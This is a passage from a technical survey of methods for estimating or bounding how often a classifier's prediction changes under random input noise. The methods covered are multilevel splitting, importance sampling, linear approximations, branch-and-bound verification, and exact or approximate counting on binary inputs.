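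On ImageNet images with uniform noise of up to 0.02 per pixel and p_c = 10⁻¹⁵, the test needed an average of 1,537 network runs per image for a ResNet50 and passed 81 of 100 images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, it passed 85% of images, while a fast formal verifier certified only 22%. The remaining 63% could be robust images that the verifier was too conservative to certify, or images whose adversarial examples are too rare or too hard for the test to find.

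A comparison on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, suggests that hidden examples are a real problem. ERAN, the formal verifier from the previous section, settled most of the 225 cases. With p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰, the last-particle test wrongly passed nine cases that ERAN did not certify, in all ten runs. Tit and colleagues conclude that p_c was not low enough, but this seems unlikely. The networks have only five inputs, so under uniform sampling a region with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ would be the size of a cube with sides one ten-billionth of each input's range, and the violating regions in all nine cases would have to be that small or smaller. More plausibly, the samples never reached the violations, or the violations lie exactly on a boundary and have no volume.

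### Using gradients and attacks

Both methods use random steps, most of which make no useful progress in an image with thousands of pixels. A neural network can also provide the gradient of the score with little extra computation. Webb and colleagues had suggested using this gradient, and Tit's group did so in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023). According to Zhao, their estimator combines gradients with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives each sample a momentum so it can travel far before the program decides whether to accept the move. This requires access to the model's internals, whereas ordinary splitting needs only its outputs.

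*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses an adversarial attack to guide importance sampling. Importance sampling draws from a substitute distribution in which flips are common, then weights each flip by its density under the real noise divided by its density under the substitute. If the noise is Gaussian and the decision boundary is flat and 4.75 standard deviations from the input, the flip probability q is 10⁻⁶. When the substitute distribution is the same noise centred on the nearest boundary point, half of the draws flip the prediction, and about 540 draws give a relative error of 10%.

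If there is a second boundary at the same distance on the opposite side, the true flip probability doubles, but almost no samples from the shifted noise reach that boundary. The estimate is still 10⁻⁶, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true value. Cérou and Guyader warn that importance sampling can do worse than simple sampling in such cases. These cases may be common. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) calls the number of separate points that such a scheme would have to cover "huge", even for a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons. Tit and Furon report accurate results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that their method depends on the attack's success and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

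In the more recent *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a different score. They train an encoder to place known failures and normal inputs in separate regions, then score each new input by its closeness to the failures. On misclassified digits, their mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of conventional subset simulation, which consistently overestimated the probability. However, they chose the scoring rule by checking candidates against the results of simple sampling, which an assessor can't do when flips are very rare. Their method also guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the estimate is at most 20 times the true value, even if the run stops early. It doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, which is the more dangerous error.

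### Flips that the samples never reach

With perfect moves and a continuous score, adaptive multilevel splitting is unbiased. In practice, the copies may not move far enough from the samples they came from. A population of 10,000 may then consist of a few tight clusters, which contain much less information than 10,000 independent draws. A simple check is to run the program again with twice as many moves and see whether the estimate stays about the same, as it should.

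Isolated regions are harder to detect. Suppose all the flips lie in a small pocket with probability 10⁻⁵, surrounded by inputs with very low scores, while a broad area elsewhere in the neighbourhood has higher scores that never quite reach zero. A starting sample of 10,000 misses the pocket about 90% of the time. The levels then rise within the broad area, and no copy can cross the low-scoring inputs to the pocket because every step has to stay above the current level, so the program returns zero. In most of the other runs, one starting sample lands in the pocket, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁴, ten times too high.

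The average over many runs is right, but five runs would all return zero about 60% of the time, and their agreement would look like evidence of precision. A simple random sample is worth running first, because a million draws would find about ten flips with a tenth of the computation needed for one level of splitting at Webb's settings. An adversarial attack is another useful check. If it finds an adversarial example in the neighbourhood and splitting returns zero, the assessor should check whether the samples failed to reach the region containing that example.

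### Tied scores on binary inputs

With yes/no features, a classifier's score may take only a few values, so many samples tie. In the five-feature example, if the score is the number of zeros minus the number of ones, the input 11110 scores −3. Under bit-flip noise with p = 0.1, 31% of samples score at least −1, and 4.7% score above 0 and change the prediction. With ρ = 0.1, the first level is −1, but 31% of samples reach it instead of 10%.

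Webb's program multiplies by the actual share of samples that survive, here 0.31. Of the samples at or above −1, 15% change the prediction, so the estimate is 0.31 × 0.15, which gives the correct 4.7%. Using exactly 10% as the surviving share, as Wang, Dong and colleagues do at intermediate levels, would give 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5%.

At p = 0.05, Webb's program loops forever. The first level is again −1, but now only 7.5% of the samples at or above it change the prediction. The next level is therefore also −1, all the samples survive, and the program multiplies the running estimate by 1. The estimate never falls to P_min, which would end the loop. Cérou and Guyader break ties by giving each sample an extra random number, which lets the program discard part of a tied group. A smaller ρ also works here, as does a finer score, such as class probabilities if the model provides them.

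Discrete inputs can also prevent samples from reaching the rare region. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the probability that a particular word fragment gets a small language model's highest output, where that probability is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Earlier methods that searched over input texts often found none that produced the rarest fragments, so they returned zero even though the true probability was positive. Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the network's internal activations, which are continuous. This makes false zeros less common, but the samples come from a fitted approximation of the real activations, and any error in the fit biases the estimate.

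### What "estimated as zero" means

If q is exactly zero, the levels never reach zero, so the program would run forever without P_min. The program returns zero when its running estimate falls below P_min before the level reaches zero. Webb and colleagues point out that any estimate from a longer run would also have been below P_min. The true flip probability can still be above P_min if the samples missed a small region where the prediction flips.

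Even with perfect sampling, an estimate of zero doesn't rule out adversarial examples, because they may have no volume or a probability below P_min. In the comparison with Wong and Kolter, P_min was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even a cube with sides 73% as long as those of the neighbourhood contains only about that fraction of the neighbourhood's volume. If every point in such a cube were an adversarial example, splitting could still correctly return zero, and an attacker might find one easily.

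A P_min that small is unnecessary for chance disturbances. A system that processes a billion images a day would take far longer than the age of the universe to encounter an event with probability 10⁻³⁰. Each additional factor of ten requires another level, so going down to 10⁻¹⁰⁹ with N = 10,000 and M = 1,000 takes about a billion network runs per image. It makes more sense to set P_min somewhat below the highest failure rate acceptable for the application.

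A report should therefore replace "q = 0" with a statement such as "splitting found no flips before its estimate fell below 10⁻¹²", and give N, M, ρ and the number of runs. It should also give the result of a simple random sample. Three million draws without a flip give only the bound q ≤ 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, but that bound doesn't depend on how well the splitting samples moved.

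## Formulas and bounds computed from the model

Sampling and splitting require many runs of the model for every input. An assessor with access to the model's weights and gradients can often calculate the flip probability with far fewer runs. The calculation is exact for linear models under Gaussian noise. For neural networks it gives an approximation or a bound, and guaranteed bounds tend to be loose or limited to small problems.

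### Linear models

A two-class linear model compares two scores, and the difference between them is the margin, u·x + b. Here u is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Let c be the margin at x, in favour of the predicted class. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every feature changes the margin by u·δ, a weighted sum of independent Gaussian errors. That sum is also Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖u‖. The prediction stays the same unless the margin falls below zero, so

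1 − q(x) = Φ(c / (σ‖u‖)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With c = 1.5, ‖u‖ = 3 and σ = 0.25, the margin is two standard deviations above zero, and q(x) = 1 − Φ(2) = 0.0228.

The ratio c/‖u‖ is also the distance from x to the decision boundary, which is 0.5 here. For a two-class linear model, q(x) = Φ(−r(x)/σ), so ranking inputs by minimum flip distance or by flip probability gives the same order of robustness. The two rankings can differ only when the boundary bends or there are more than two classes.

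If the errors are correlated with covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of the margin becomes √(uᵀΣu). Han and colleagues also extend the formula to other kinds of independent noise. By the central limit theorem, a weighted sum of many small independent errors is approximately Gaussian, as long as a few features don't dominate the sum. The approximation is weakest for rare flips. For example, uniform noise can change the margin only by a limited amount, so the true flip probability may be exactly zero where the formula gives a small positive number.

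### Why failure probabilities don't add up

With several classes, the prediction stays the same only if the original class still scores higher than every other class. The two-class formula gives the probability that each other class, considered separately, scores higher than the original. Adding these probabilities can overstate q(x), because the sum counts a perturbation twice if it raises two classes above the original.

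Suppose two rival classes are each two standard deviations away, so that each overtakes the original class with probability 2.28%. If their weight differences point in the same direction, the same perturbations cross both boundaries and q(x) is 2.28%. If they are perpendicular, the two events are independent and q(x) is 4.50%. The sum, 4.55%, is correct only if they point in opposite directions. The sum can also exceed 100%. With nine rivals at 20% each, it would be 180%.

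Han and colleagues handle the overlap with the multivariate normal distribution function:

1 − q(x) = Φ_R(z₁, …, z_{C−1}), with zᵢ = cᵢ / (σ‖uᵢ‖).

C is the number of classes, and cᵢ and uᵢ are the margin and weight difference for rival class i. Φ_R is the probability that C − 1 standard normal variables with correlation matrix R all stay below their limits. The entries of R are the cosines of the angles between the weight differences. Han and colleagues found strong correlations in practice, so the separate probabilities cannot be multiplied together and Φ_R has no closed form. Software usually evaluates it by sampling. For a ten-class image model, each sample consists of nine numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values, and sampling does not require running the model.

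### Two approximations for neural networks

The margins of a neural network aren't linear, so Han and colleagues replace each with a linear function near x and then apply the formula. Their Taylor estimator uses the margin and its gradient at x. Their MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator uses the average margin and average gradient over several noisy copies of x, which amounts to linearising a noise-averaged model.

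The difference matters when the boundary curves. Suppose the two-class example has 3,072 features and its margin also falls by 0.0039 times the squared length of the perturbation. The squared length is close to nσ² = 192 in almost every draw, so the curvature lowers the margin by about 0.75. The Taylor estimator still gives 2.3% because the gradient at x is unchanged. The MMSE estimator uses the average margin of 0.75, which is one standard deviation above zero, and gives 15.9%, very close to the true probability.

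Han and colleagues derive error bounds for quadratic boundaries. The bounds grow with the noise and with the boundary's curvature relative to its slope. For more than two classes, their bounds multiply the terms for the rival classes. This can't be correct, because the product is zero if one boundary is curved and another is flat, even though the curved boundary still causes an error.

The experiments compared the estimators with sampling, using 10,000 random draws per image. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, MMSE came closest to the sampling results, with Taylor slightly behind, and both were more accurate at low noise. MMSE stayed accurate at higher noise levels when the network was trained with a penalty on large gradients, which makes the network closer to linear around each input.

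This comparison can't show whether the formulas are accurate for flips much rarer than one in 10,000, where they would save the most work. Errors in the margin also matter most for rare flips. Overstating the margin by one standard deviation turns a flip probability of 15.9% into an estimate of 2.3%, a factor of seven, but turns 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ into 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of about 110.

For 50 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card, sampling took 19 minutes and 56 seconds, the Taylor estimator 2 seconds and the MMSE estimator 6 seconds. These timings make the formulas about 600 and 200 times faster than sampling, although the paper's text gives speed-ups of 35 and 17. The MMSE timing used five noisy copies per image, but the accuracy tests used 500, which could take up to about 10 minutes. Sampling was also slow, at about 420 model runs per second, less than a third of the speed Webb's group reached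 on another network.

Han and colleagues also propose a closed-form substitute for the multivariate normal function, 1/(1 + Σ exp(−zᵢ)), and report that it works well in practice. However, it can be far off for a single input. In the linear two-class example, it gives a flip probability of 11.9%, while the correct value is 2.3%.

### Softmax confidence and differences between classes

Most classifiers compute a confidence for each prediction, using the softmax function to turn class scores into numbers that add up to 1. With two classes and a margin of 1.5, the confidence is 82%. This confidence doesn't depend on the noise level or on how quickly the margin changes. If ‖u‖ were 12 instead of 3, the confidence would still be 82%, but the flip probability at σ = 0.25 would rise from 2.3% to 31%. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the confidence to almost 100% without changing any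 predictions. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, softmax confidence was the least accurate of the estimates that Han and colleagues compared. It seemed to work at very low noise only because most confidences and most probabilities of an unchanged prediction were close to 1.

Images whose predictions changed most easily tended to have neutral colours and an object that blended into the background. Images with stable predictions were usually bright, with strong contrast.

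Han and colleagues also found large differences between classes. The CIFAR-10 network was much more robust on frogs than on aeroplanes, and a network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, was much more robust on sandals than on pullovers. Sampling gave very similar distributions for each class, so the approximation didn't cause these differences. An average over the whole dataset would hide them, so an assessor should report results by class if some classes matter more than others.

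### Enclosing the network between linear functions

An approximation may be too high or too low, and the assessor usually can't tell which. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018; published at ICML 2019) calculates bounds instead. It builds on worst-case verifiers that find two linear functions, one below the margin between the original class and a rival and one above it, everywhere in the neighbourhood. Whenever the lower function is positive, so is the margin. The probability that the lower function is positive is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the original class beats that rival.

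For noise that is independent between features, symmetric and never larger than ε on any feature, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(the rival overtakes) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖a‖²)),

where a is the weight vector of the lower function and μ is its value at x, which must be positive. The bound covers one rival at a time. Here adding is safe, because double counting can only make an upper bound larger. Nine rivals at 0.01% each give q(x) ≤ 0.09%.

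Allowing a tiny failure probability would greatly increase the certified radius if the linear function stayed the same as the neighbourhood grew. With 784 equal weights, ‖a‖ = 3 and μ = 1.5, the worst-case guarantee ends at ε = 0.018, while the probability bound stays below 0.01% up to ε = 0.117. The gains in the experiments were much smaller because the linear functions fit the network less closely as the neighbourhood grows. For a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons, accepting a 0.01% failure probability raised the average certified radius from 0.0275 to 0.0491. Accepting a 95% failure probability raised it only to 0.0531, so the radius was limited by the linear functions rather than the noise.

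The method adds almost no computation to the worst-case analysis. On a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, Weng and colleagues used it to raise the certified radius by 16%, to 0.00264. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius is smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

The Gaussian version is not a guarantee, because the linear functions enclose the margin only inside the neighbourhood and Gaussian noise can leave it. Weng and colleagues set the standard deviation to at most a third of the radius so that 99.7% of the noise stays inside, but that figure applies to a single pixel. If the pixel errors are independent and have a standard deviation of a third of the radius, all 784 pixels of a digit image stay inside together only about 12% of the time. To reach 99.7% for the whole image, the radius would have to be about 4.6 standard deviations,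 and the assessor would still need to add the other 0.3% to the bound on q(x).

*BaB-prob* tests how often such bounds can determine whether a prediction survives Gaussian noise with probability at least 95%. On digit classifiers, a reimplementation of Weng's method succeeded in 70% of cases for a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, but in only 7% for one with ten hidden layers of 1,024. Each attempt took a few hundredths of a second, so the method is worth trying before slower ones.

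### Concentration inequalities

Hoeffding's inequality is one of a family of results that limit how often a random quantity strays far from its average. Many of them come from the Cramér–Chernoff method. For a random quantity Z, such as the fall in the margin, and any λ > 0,

P(Z ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λt) E[e^(λZ)].

The assessor chooses the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. In the linear example, the margin has to fall by two standard deviations, and the best bound is e⁻², or 13.5%. The true probability is 2.3%, so the bound is about six times the true value even though the distribution of the margin is known exactly.

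Zhao describes two ways of applying this inequality to neural networks. Couellan's method follows the uncertainty through each layer to obtain an upper bound on the probability of a large change in the output. The method of Pautov and co-authors combines the inequality with random sampling. It needs only the model's outputs and also covers changes such as rotations and shifts.

A bound that uses a sample average in place of E[e^(λZ)] is an estimate, and it may fall below the true flip probability. The average depends heavily on rare, very large values of e^(λZ), which a small sample easily misses. If Z is Gaussian and the flip probability is one in a million, estimating the average at the best λ to within 10% relative error would take about 600 billion draws, compared with 100 million for estimating q(x) directly. Such a bound needs an allowance for sampling error, and an exact binomial interval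 is often better.

### Splitting the region until the bounds meet

An assessor can tighten a loose bound by dividing the neighbourhood into smaller parts and bounding the model on each part. This approach is called branch and bound. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, apply it as follows:

1. Start with one box that contains all possible inputs, and with the bounds 0 ≤ q(x) ≤ 1.
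2. Calculate limits on the margin for the boxes with the highest probability.
3. If the prediction flips everywhere in a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it flips nowhere, subtract that probability from the upper bound.
4. Cut the undecided boxes in two and repeat.

For example, the loan applicant from the first section has a true score of 52, and uniform errors of up to 5 points put the recorded score between 47 and 57. The lender approves scores of at least 50. Cutting the range of recorded scores at 52 shows that the upper half never leads to a rejection, so q(x) ≤ 0.5. Cutting the lower half at 49.5 shows that scores from 47 to 49.5 always lead to a rejection, so q(x) ≥ 0.25. Two more cuts lower the upper bound to 0.3125, close to the true value of 0.3.

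The bounds are valid whenever the program stops. Boetius and colleagues also prove that they converge on the true probability if ties between classes have probability zero and the program chooses its cuts suitably. The cutting rule that was fastest in their tests doesn't meet the proof's conditions, but a variant does and performs about as well. The program must calculate the probability of a box, which is easy when features have independent errors. For correlated Gaussian noise, it can start from independent noise and create the correlations with a linear layer added in front of the network. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, because the program doesn't correct for rounding errors.

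One test used three of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. It bounded the share of a region of inputs that violates a safety property, which is calculated in the same way as a flip probability. The table gives the bounds after different running times, along with exact values from a slower program that took 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network.

| Network | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour | Exact |
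|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% |

A million random draws would estimate a rate of 1.43% to within about 0.02 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The hour of computation gives a much wider range, but that range is certain to contain the true rate.

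Boetius and colleagues also measured robustness directly, by perturbing two of the five inputs around 25 reference points. Bounding the probability of one class at one point took 21 seconds on average, compared with the 33 minutes reported for an earlier method.

The main obstacle is the number of input features. Cutting each of n features once produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is 32 for ACAS Xu but a number with more than 900 digits for a CIFAR-10 image. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also identifies exponential growth in computation in high dimensions as the weakness of this approach. On a set of census problems, Boetius's program handled seven input variables in under 30 minutes but could not finish with eight in the one hour allowed. Network size mattered much less, and a single layer of 10,000 neurons made little difference.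 A method that is fast for every network is unlikely to exist, because the general problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Some models with binary inputs do allow exact counts.

*BaB-prob* splits on neurons rather than inputs. A ReLU neuron, the most common type, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The linear functions that enclose the network are loose only because some neurons may be positive for part of the neighbourhood and negative for the rest. The program splits on such a neuron by treating the two cases separately, so the neuron is exactly linear in each. Since a network has a finite number of neurons, the bounds must eventually meet.

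The next table gives the share of problems that each method settled within two minutes. The question is again whether a prediction stays the same with probability at least 95%. For *BaB-prob*, the table shows the better of two versions.

| Network | Weng's method | Boetius's method | *BaB-prob* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 hidden layers of 256 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
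| CIFAR-10, largest convolutional network | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| ACAS Xu | 10% | 92% | 48% |

Splitting on neurons works better for images, and splitting on inputs works better when there are only a few of them. But neuron splits produce irregular regions whose probabilities are hard to calculate, so in these experiments *BaB-prob* estimated them by sampling, which makes its guarantees statistical. At this threshold, simple random sampling gives the same kind of guarantee with far less computation, since 180 draws with no flips are enough to support q(x) ≤ 5% with 99.99% confidence. Neuron splitting would provide certainty, which sampling can't, if the program calculated the probabilities exactly. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) also gives up certainty, to obtain tighter linear bounds, and calls its method "probabilistically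 sound".

### Estimate, statistical bound or sound bound

A bound is sound if it holds with certainty under its stated assumptions. Papers also use words such as "certified" and "verified" for statistical bounds, so readers should check where the probabilities came from. The wording in the table uses the linear example, where the true flip probability is 2.28%. The statistical bound in the table is based on 228 flips in 10,000 draws.

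| Type of figure | Methods | Suitable wording | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Taylor and MMSE formulas of Han and colleagues | "q is about 2.3%" | Curvature can make it too high or too low by an unknown amount |
| Statistical bound | Random sampling with an exact interval; *BaB-prob* with sampled probabilities | "q is at most 2.6%, with 95% confidence" | An unlucky sample makes it wrong at the stated rate |
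| Sound bound | Weng and colleagues with bounded noise; Cramér–Chernoff bounds without sampling; Boetius and colleagues, apart from rounding errors | "q is at most 13.5%" | It may be too loose to be useful, and it fails if the noise breaks the assumptions |

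## Counting prediction changes exactly on binary inputs

With yes/no features, the neighbourhood of x contains finitely many inputs, so an assessor can in principle find the exact flip probability by counting. If all the inputs in the neighbourhood are equally likely, q(x) is the number of those inputs whose prediction differs from that of x, divided by the size of the neighbourhood. In the five-feature example, this gave 6/16 for x = 11110 and a radius of 2.

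Bit-flip noise reverses each feature independently with probability p, so an input at Hamming distance d from x has probability pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and q(x) is the sum of these probabilities over all inputs in the other class. Computing q(x) is a case of weighted model counting, which Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020) define in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*. Each yes/no variable has a weight w for "yes" and 1 − w for "no", and the weight of an input is the product of its variables' weights. The weighted count is the total weight of the inputs that satisfy a condition. To reproduce bit-flip noise, the assessor sets w to 1 − p for features that are 1 in x and to p for features that are 0.

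### Decision diagrams

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) represents a two-class classifier in a form that makes this sum easy to compute. Like a decision tree, it has a node for each test of a feature, two branches from each node and a class at the end of every path. Unlike most trees, it tests features in the same order on every path and merges paths when the rest of the decision is the same. For the rule "at least three of five", the decision after the first few features depends only on how many more ones the input needs, so merging leaves nine nodes, compared with 31 in a full tree.

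Let Q be the probability that a noisy copy of x that has reached a given node ends up in the other class. Q is 1 at the end point for the other class and 0 at the end point for the class of x. At every other node,

Q = (1 − p) × Q(unflipped branch) + p × Q(flipped branch),

where the unflipped branch is the one for the feature's value in x. The assessor starts at the end points and works back to the first feature, where Q equals q(x). The table does this for x = 11110 and p = 0.1.

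| Feature | Ones still needed | Calculation | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.9 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.91 |
| Third | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Third | 2 | 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.91 | 0.172 |
| Third | 3 | 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.919 |
| Second | 2 | 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.172 | 0.0253 |
| Second | 3 | 0.9 × 0.172 + 0.1 × 0.919 | 0.2467 |
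| First | 3 | 0.9 × 0.0253 + 0.1 × 0.2467 | 0.04744 |

The result matches the 0.04744 computed from the full list of 32 inputs. The OBDD saves little work with so few features, but a majority vote over 101 features has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, and its OBDD has only 2,601 nodes.

The same method works if each feature has its own flip rate. Shi and colleagues give a version for the minimum flip distance, which replaces the weighted average with the smaller of the distance on the unflipped branch and one plus the distance on the flipped branch. A third version stores at each node the number of inputs at each distance that lead to the other class. This takes more memory but gives the flip probability for every p at once.

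The calculation requires only that no path tests the same feature twice. The order of features can differ between paths, so the calculation works directly on an ordinary decision tree with yes/no features. Other classifiers must first be converted to a decision diagram, which can be exponentially large. The diagram's size often depends on the order of the features, and finding the best order is NP-hard, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) note in *BDD4BNN*.

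For linear models, the size of the decision diagram depends largely on the precision of the weights. With 100 binary features and whole-number weights between −10 and 10, the weighted sum can take at most 1,001 values, so about 100,000 nodes are enough. Shi's group varied the precision for single neurons with 256 binary inputs, which are roughly logistic regressions, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Rounding the weights to two digits kept the accuracy at 98.6%, and rounding to one digit reduced it only to about 97.8%. With five digits, all ten attempts to build the diagram ran out of memory. An exact count for a rounded model applies only to that model, so the assessor should either deploy the rounded model or check how often its predictions differ from the original's.

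### Why counting is harder than searching

Shi's group proved that deciding whether r(x) exceeds k is coNP-complete. A single adversarial example within k flips shows that it does not, and running the classifier on that example confirms this. Proving that no such example exists is the difficult part. A flip probability also depends on how many of these examples there are, so computing it exactly is a counting problem. Counting problems of this kind belong to a class called #P, and researchers widely believe that the hardest of them are much harder than the corresponding search problems.

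*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares the two tasks for three kinds of model with yes/no inputs. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows at most as a power of the model's size.

| Model | Is there a flip within k features? | How many inputs are in a class? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or diagram | Fast | Fast |
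| Linear model | Fast | #P-complete |
| Multilayer network | NP-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear model, finding a set of flips that changes the prediction is easy because the assessor can flip the features that reduce the margin most, one after another, until the prediction changes. Counting all the sets of flips that change it has no such shortcut. Choosing a small flip rate p doesn't help. With n features, the probability that the prediction changes is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so a fast way to calculate it at n + 1 different rates would also give the number of inputs in the other class.

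*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that even the search is usually hard for combinations of models. But *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) gives a method for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The method finds the minimum flip distance and every set of that many flips that changes the decision. That distance and those sets are enough to approximate q(x) at very low flip rates.

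An assessor who only needs r(x) can use a SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a logical formula. An exact q(x) requires a decision diagram or a model counter, which counts the solutions. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a SAT solver and model counters on 960 questions about small networks. For every question, the SAT solver determined whether an adversarial example existed, taking at most 75 seconds each time. Their approximate counter finished 868 of the questions, and the exact counter Ganak finished 424.

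These results rule out a counting method that is fast for every model but still allow estimates from random sampling. Exact counting is worth the effort when the assessor needs certainty or when changes are too rare to sample.

### Two digit networks with similar accuracy

Shi's group used diagrams to compare two networks that tell handwritten 1s from 2s in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. Each network reduces the 256 pixels to a grid of 49 neurons, then to nine, then to a single output, and every neuron outputs 0 or 1. The networks differ only in the random seed for their parameters. The group turned each neuron into a diagram, connected the diagrams into a circuit and converted the circuit into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact relative of the OBDD.

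| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average minimum flip distance, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Largest minimum flip distance | 27 | 13 |
| Average minimum flip distance, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

Accuracy barely reflects the difference in distance. The networks differ in distance more than threefold over all possible images, but only about 1.7-fold over real digits from the test set. Nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look like random static, so the test-set figure is the better guide to practical use.

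The average over all possible images comes from what the paper calls Algorithm 1:

1. Start with the set of all inputs in class 1.
2. Keep only the inputs that would stay in the set whichever single feature flipped. These are at least two flips from the other class.
3. Repeat step 2 on the smaller set to find the inputs that are at least three flips away, and continue until the set is empty.
4. Subtract the size of each set from the one before it to get the number of inputs at each exact distance.
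5. Do the same for class 0 and average the distances.

For the five-feature classifier, the sets for class 1 contain 16, 6 and 1 inputs. Ten inputs are one flip from the other class, five are two flips away and one is three flips away, for a total of 23 flips. Class 0 gives the same total, so the average distance is 46/32, as before. With 256 pixels, the program can't list the sets, so it stores each one as a diagram. Combining these diagrams many times can still take exponential time.

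Algorithm 1 averages distances, not flip probabilities. Step 2 removes an input if at least one of its neighbours is outside the set, however many are. The algorithm therefore does not count adversarial examples, although the flip probability depends on their number. For example, the dictator and parity functions described earlier have the same average distance but very different noise sensitivity.

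Shi's group prefers Network 1 because it should better resist both adversarial perturbations and noise. The distances directly support the claim about adversarial perturbations, but resistance to noise also depends on how many images at each distance change class. Weighted counting on the same diagrams would give the flip probability for every test image.

A stable prediction may not be a sensible one, as another of their networks shows. This network tells 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy. For one image of a 0, three white pixels guarantee the prediction, whatever the other 253 pixels are. Under bit-flip noise with p = 0.01, the prediction therefore stays the same with probability at least 0.99³, or 97%. But when the group filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a 1, the network still classified it as a 0.

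### Approximate counting with NPAQ

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) counts adversarial examples for binarised networks, in which the weights are +1 or −1 and each hidden neuron has only two possible outputs. A neuron switches on when enough of its inputs match its weights, which a logical formula can express exactly. The paper's program, NPAQ, combines the formulas for all the neurons with the conditions that the input is within the chosen distance of x and that the prediction is different. Each distinct input that satisfies the combined formula is an adversarial example.

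NPAQ then estimates the number of solutions by adding random parity conditions, such as "an odd number of these pixels are white". Each condition removes about half of the solutions. Once only a few remain, a SAT solver can list them all, and NPAQ doubles the count once for each condition added. For example, if 20 solutions remain after ten conditions, the estimate is 20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480.

The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Baluta's group used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so if the true flip probability is 10%, the estimate should fall between 5.6% and 18% at least 80% of the time. This range is wide, but it would be equally wide in relative terms for a flip probability of one in a billion, where simple sampling would find no flips. Actual errors may be smaller, since reducing ε to 0.1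 changed the counts by less than 10% on three questions about a different dataset. Those runs took 11 to 26 times as long.

The models in the paper have between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. The robustness tests used four networks that classified digits shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, with accuracies of 76% to 88%. For 30 test images, NPAQ counted the adversarial examples with up to two flipped pixels, and with exactly three, four and five. In the network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the average share of perturbed images that were adversarial rose from 11% with up to two flips to 22% with exactly five.

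Each count had a 24-hour limit, and 26 of the 480 ran out of time. Seventeen of these were for the largest network with five flips, so the average share of 39% in that case comes from only 13 of the 30 images.

NPAQ gives all inputs equal weight, and Baluta's group leaves weighted counting to future work. An assessor can still use NPAQ's counts for bit-flip noise, because q(x) can be computed from the share of changed predictions at each distance. With 100 pixels and p = 0.01, 99.95% of noisy copies have at most five flips.

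But simpler methods would have worked for these tests. A 10 × 10 image has only 5,051 images within two flips of it, and running the network on all of them gives an exact count in seconds. Five flips give 75 million images, which would take 15 hours at the speed that Webb's group reached with a network roughly 40 times larger than NPAQ's largest. Sampling would be faster. At a flip probability of 11%, 100 random draws would meet NPAQ's accuracy guarantee. NPAQ is better suited to inputs with more features and to very rare changes.

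### Exact counting with BDD4BNN

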